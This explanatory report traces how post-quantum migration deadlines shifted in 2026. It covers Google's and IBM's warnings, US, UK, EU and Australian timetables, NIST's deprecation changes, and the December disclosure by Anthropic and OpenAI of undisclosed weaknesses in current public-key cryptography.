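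According to CSO Online, Google gave three reasons for the new date: progress in quantum hardware, progress in error correction, and lower estimates of what it takes to factor large numbers. The third reason concerns RSA, and Gidney had published his much lower estimate for RSA-2048 in 2025, so Google could have justified the date from public results alone. But it also had its unpublished elliptic-curve circuits, which Gidney had improved roughly ten months earlier. The paper's result may have led Google to set the deadline, although its publication can't have. Westerbaan seems to have thought the result did, since he told CSO Online in April about "three breakthroughs that scared Google".

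PQShield's *Improved Quantum Attacks on Elliptic Curves* (2026) suggests that the deadline and Google's atomic programme, announced in the same week, may mean Google is treating quantum computers as urgent. PQShield sells post-quantum software, so it benefits from that reading.

Westerbaan infers that Google fears a code-breaking machine by 2030. Gidney, a researcher at Google, gives this some support by putting the chance that one will arrive too soon for some companies at 10 to 50 per cent. But he is only one researcher, and he was speaking of a less definite period than "by 2030". Google also had a commercial reason to choose 2029, because draft US guidance already called for phasing out some of the older keys after 2030, and a supplier has to be ready before its customers' deadlines.

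Mark Pecen, who chairs a committee on quantum technologies at the European standards body ETSI, told CSO Online that Google had shifted from predicting Q-Day to managing the risk before it. This seems the most accurate reading, since the deadline shows that Google considers a code-breaking machine around 2030 plausible enough to prepare for, but not that it expects one by then.

### IBM's warning about 2029

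Michael Osborne, chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, the company's post-quantum business, would not rule out quantum attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029. PYMNTS reported this as a prediction of "quantum moonshot attacks", a much stronger claim. A moonshot presumably means an enormously expensive effort to break one important key. Osborne gave no odds, so his warning is compatible with Westerbaan's guess of 1 per cent for the same year.

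His date is also the year IBM hopes to have an error-corrected quantum computer, according to Costello, a cryptographer at Queensland University of Technology. That machine might not be large enough to break a key. IBM builds quantum computers and sells protection against them, so it benefits if people believe both will matter soon.

Matthew Green took the opposite view in April, writing that he would bet "huge amounts of money" against a code-breaking quantum computer by 2029 or even 2035. According to CyberScoop's *Why is the timeline to quantum-proof everything constantly shrinking?*, his reason is that quantum computers lack immediate uses lucrative enough to fund the step from research to practical machines. This is a reasonable objection, but a government might pay for code-breaking itself, and investors have already given Oratomic hundreds of millions of dollars without waiting for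 profits.

Governments competing with one another could also supply the money. Andrew McLaughlin of SandboxAQ, a company that works on AI and quantum technology, told CyberScoop that the concern came down to "hardware, math and China". The article's example is Huanyuan 1, a 100-qubit Chinese machine with reported orders worth more than 40 million yuan, or about $5.6 million. Those orders are evidence of a very small market, and the machine has about a hundredth of the qubits in Oratomic's smallest design.

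### The official timetables

Most governments had set their dates before the papers came out, and only the United States is known to have made large changes since.

| Body | Before the papers | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | federal government by 2035 | most important systems by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures |
| NIST | some keys, including RSA-2048, deprecated after 2030; all vulnerable keys disallowed after 2035 | all vulnerable keys deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035, with a faster schedule promised |
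| NSA, for national security systems | new purchases from 1 January 2027; older equipment by 2033 | same purchasing date, with a call to speed up |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | high-priority work by January 2031 | same date, with a call to speed up sensitive systems |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 2030 | no reported change |
| European Union | start by the end of 2026; essential infrastructure by 2030 | no reported change |

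Axelspire's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* gives the NSA's two dates as they stood in April. Costello described Australia's date that month as existing guidance. In *Tech companies warn that future quantum computers could crack today’s digital security*, Kitson (2026) dates the European plan to 2025 and writes that the EU "requires" essential infrastructure to finish by 2030. "Requires" may be too strong. Daryl Flack, of the British security company Avella, told CSO Online that the UK and EU roadmaps give direction but don't compel anyone to act.

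### What changed in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June, twelve weeks after the papers appeared. Some early reports, including one by The Hacker News (2026), give the number as 14409. A 2022 presidential memorandum had set the previous target of 2035.

The White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives federal agencies until 31 December 2030 to move some systems to post-quantum key agreement, and another year to replace the signatures. It covers only "high value assets" and systems whose failure would do the most harm, and it excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules. Reports that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 simplify it a good deal.

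That is the reverse of the priority that Google and Westerbaan chose. Trump gives two threats as reasons for acting, an adversary who is recording traffic now and the arrival of large quantum computers. The order of the deadlines makes sense against the first threat. But an agency could meet both deadlines and still spend most of 2031 accepting signatures that a quantum computer could forge.

The order may have its widest effect through government purchasing. By 19 December 2026, regulators must propose a rule requiring covered contractors to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Flack had complained in April that vendors were waiting for customers to ask for the new cryptography while customers were waiting for regulators. A purchasing rule would address both problems, at least for companies that sell to the US government. NIST must also move some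 of its own systems as a trial by the end of 2027.

It is hard to tell how much the March papers influenced any of this. Trump's text mentions neither paper. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation* notes that the administration had already committed to post-quantum migration in its cyber strategy. That strategy dates from March, and the papers came out at the very end of the month. The papers could have helped officials choose 2030 instead of a later year, but the policy was already under way.

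NIST made a less noticed change in October. It lets people keep using a "deprecated" algorithm if they accept the risk, but not a "disallowed" one. In the earlier draft, NIST planned to deprecate after 2030 only the class of keys that is weaker against ordinary computers, according to a copy of the draft table from the energy industry body NAESB. That class includes RSA-2048 but not P-256, so P-256 would have kept full approval until 2035.

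This order was backwards for quantum attacks, which break P-256 more easily than RSA-2048. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST's final report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) confirms that the final cut-off remained 2035.

This change fits the March papers' findings on elliptic curves better than any other official change, but the papers may not have caused it. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, connect the report to Trump's order, and a single date of 2030 is also easier to reconcile with the order than two dates would have been.

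### A separate discovery in December

NIST's new timetable lasted about five weeks before the agency promised a faster one. This time the cause was AI.

On 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency also disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but named neither the systems nor the companies (release quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

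The NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a significant threat. On the same day, however, it said in a joint statement with two other agencies that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Both descriptions could be true. An attack might be too expensive to use widely but still worrying for a few valuable targets, or it might not work yet but seem likely to improve. Nobody has published enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

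The intended audience also explains some of the urgency. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance was aimed mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors. Equipment on such networks may stay in service for decades. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, points out that the NSA's rule for new purchases was also due to take effect 30 days later. The agency therefore had reason to send a reminder anyway. Its instructions were mostly preparatory: list the public-key algorithms in use, modernise the systems that manage keys and certificates, decide what to do with equipment that can't be updated, and move web-style connections to the current version of TLS.

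Many readers confused this discovery with Anthropic's published work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which had come out two days earlier. Otto presented the NSA's call as a response to that work, which would have been strange, because a weakness in the new standards is not a reason to adopt them faster. Kitson's headline instead attributed the technology companies' alarm to future quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, explains that the published finding concerns the new standards, while the unpublished one is known to affect only some of the cryptography in use today.

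### The companies and other agencies respond

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance in a short joint statement. They urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible, but set no common date and gave no details of the discovery.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, went further, writing that the company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, called the tone "slightly unhelpful" and noted that Prince later moderated it. Prince's advice about what to replace was reasonable, since quantum computers threaten both RSA and elliptic-curve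 keys, but it is weaker evidence that AI had found a flaw in both.

British officials confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was real and previously undisclosed, and agreed that there was no immediate threat. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, told organisations with sensitive data or complex systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. His advice is noticeably less urgent than the American message and seems better suited to small businesses that depend on suppliers for nearly all their cryptography.

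NIST (2026) responded the same day, saying that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. It also wants to reconsider how long the older algorithms will remain adequate. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that the agency plans to publish a faster timetable for withdrawing them but had not yet given the new dates.

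Google's new date applies only to certificate authorities' P-256 keys. Chrome will stop trusting them in March 2027 and will then show a full-page warning to anyone visiting a site that depends on one. Google also encouraged website operators to stop using P-256 for their own servers' keys. It didn't explain why it singled out that curve, which increased suspicion that the secret discovery concerned P-256. The timing makes a connection plausible, but the March paper would also have been a reason to retire the curve.

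Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers on 5 December. Their joint statement describes weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" that have always existed, not a software bug that an update could fix. It adds that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. The two companies' own target is mid-2027, and sooner for critical systems. That is at least two years ahead of Google's general deadline, if Google uses all of 2029, and slightly ahead of Cloudflare's new one.

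### What outsiders make of the secret

Before the companies' statement, Postlethwaite listed three things that might have prompted the warnings: a better attack using ordinary computers, a better attack using quantum computers, or a better way of correcting a quantum computer's errors. He thought an efficient attack running on an ordinary computer would be fairly serious, but saw nothing public that made any of the three more likely.

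The third possibility is hard to reconcile with the statement of 5 December, because better error correction would not be a weakness in the mathematics of today's cryptography. The other two remain open, and the difference between them matters a great deal for the deadlines. If the attack needs a quantum computer, defenders have until somebody builds one, but if an ordinary computer is enough, they can't use the size of the machines in the Google and Oratomic papers to estimate how long they have.

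Filippo Valsorda believes the attack runs on ordinary computers. In a passage Tsai quotes, he reasons that a new quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without a big advance in hardware, which none of the announcements mentioned. He concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 may be acceptable for a short time.

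His evidence for the second conclusion was the NSA's choice of algorithms. The agency wanted operators to search for the smaller curves, but still allowed P-384 and RSA for root keys. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) trusts Valsorda's judgement but is less confident about what these choices show. The NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would have made the same choices with or without a new attack.

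Hurst's objection is strong because it removes most of the reason to treat the list as a clue, but it doesn't show that the small curves are safe. Valsorda's argument about ordinary computers isn't conclusive either, since the agencies grouped the discoveries with quantum computing and might consider a quantum attack that needs fewer resources significant for systems that have to last for decades. Hurst points out that the planned replacement is the same either way, so nobody needs to settle the question to know what to do.

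Other experts mostly urged calm without discouraging upgrades. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton told the Science Media Centre that the weaknesses were theoretical and had no practical use at present, partly because of cost, but he still called it a watershed moment. Cost may well be part of the reason, but the published statements confirm only that there is no immediate threat. Johnson notes that it is also unclear from the statements whether the flaws only weaken some mathematical assumptions or completely break the affected systems.

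Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed much less than Google did in March. They haven't named the target or published any figures or proof. They say they restricted access to the findings, consulted the government about what to disclose, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. If the attack does work on ordinary computers, they have a better case for secrecy than Google had, because an attacker wouldn't have to wait for new hardware.

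With so little information made public, people can't tell which systems to fix first. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, calls panic an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, should explain the problem to the public. The NSA protects the government's communications but also spies on other people's, and he thinks the official process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw already favours secrecy.

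Anthropic and OpenAI argue that research should continue because other laboratories will make similar discoveries anyway. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Soghoian agrees that telling AI companies to stop would be unwise and wouldn't work. By 7 December he was citing a Reuters report that the NSA had already halted the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for resuming it.
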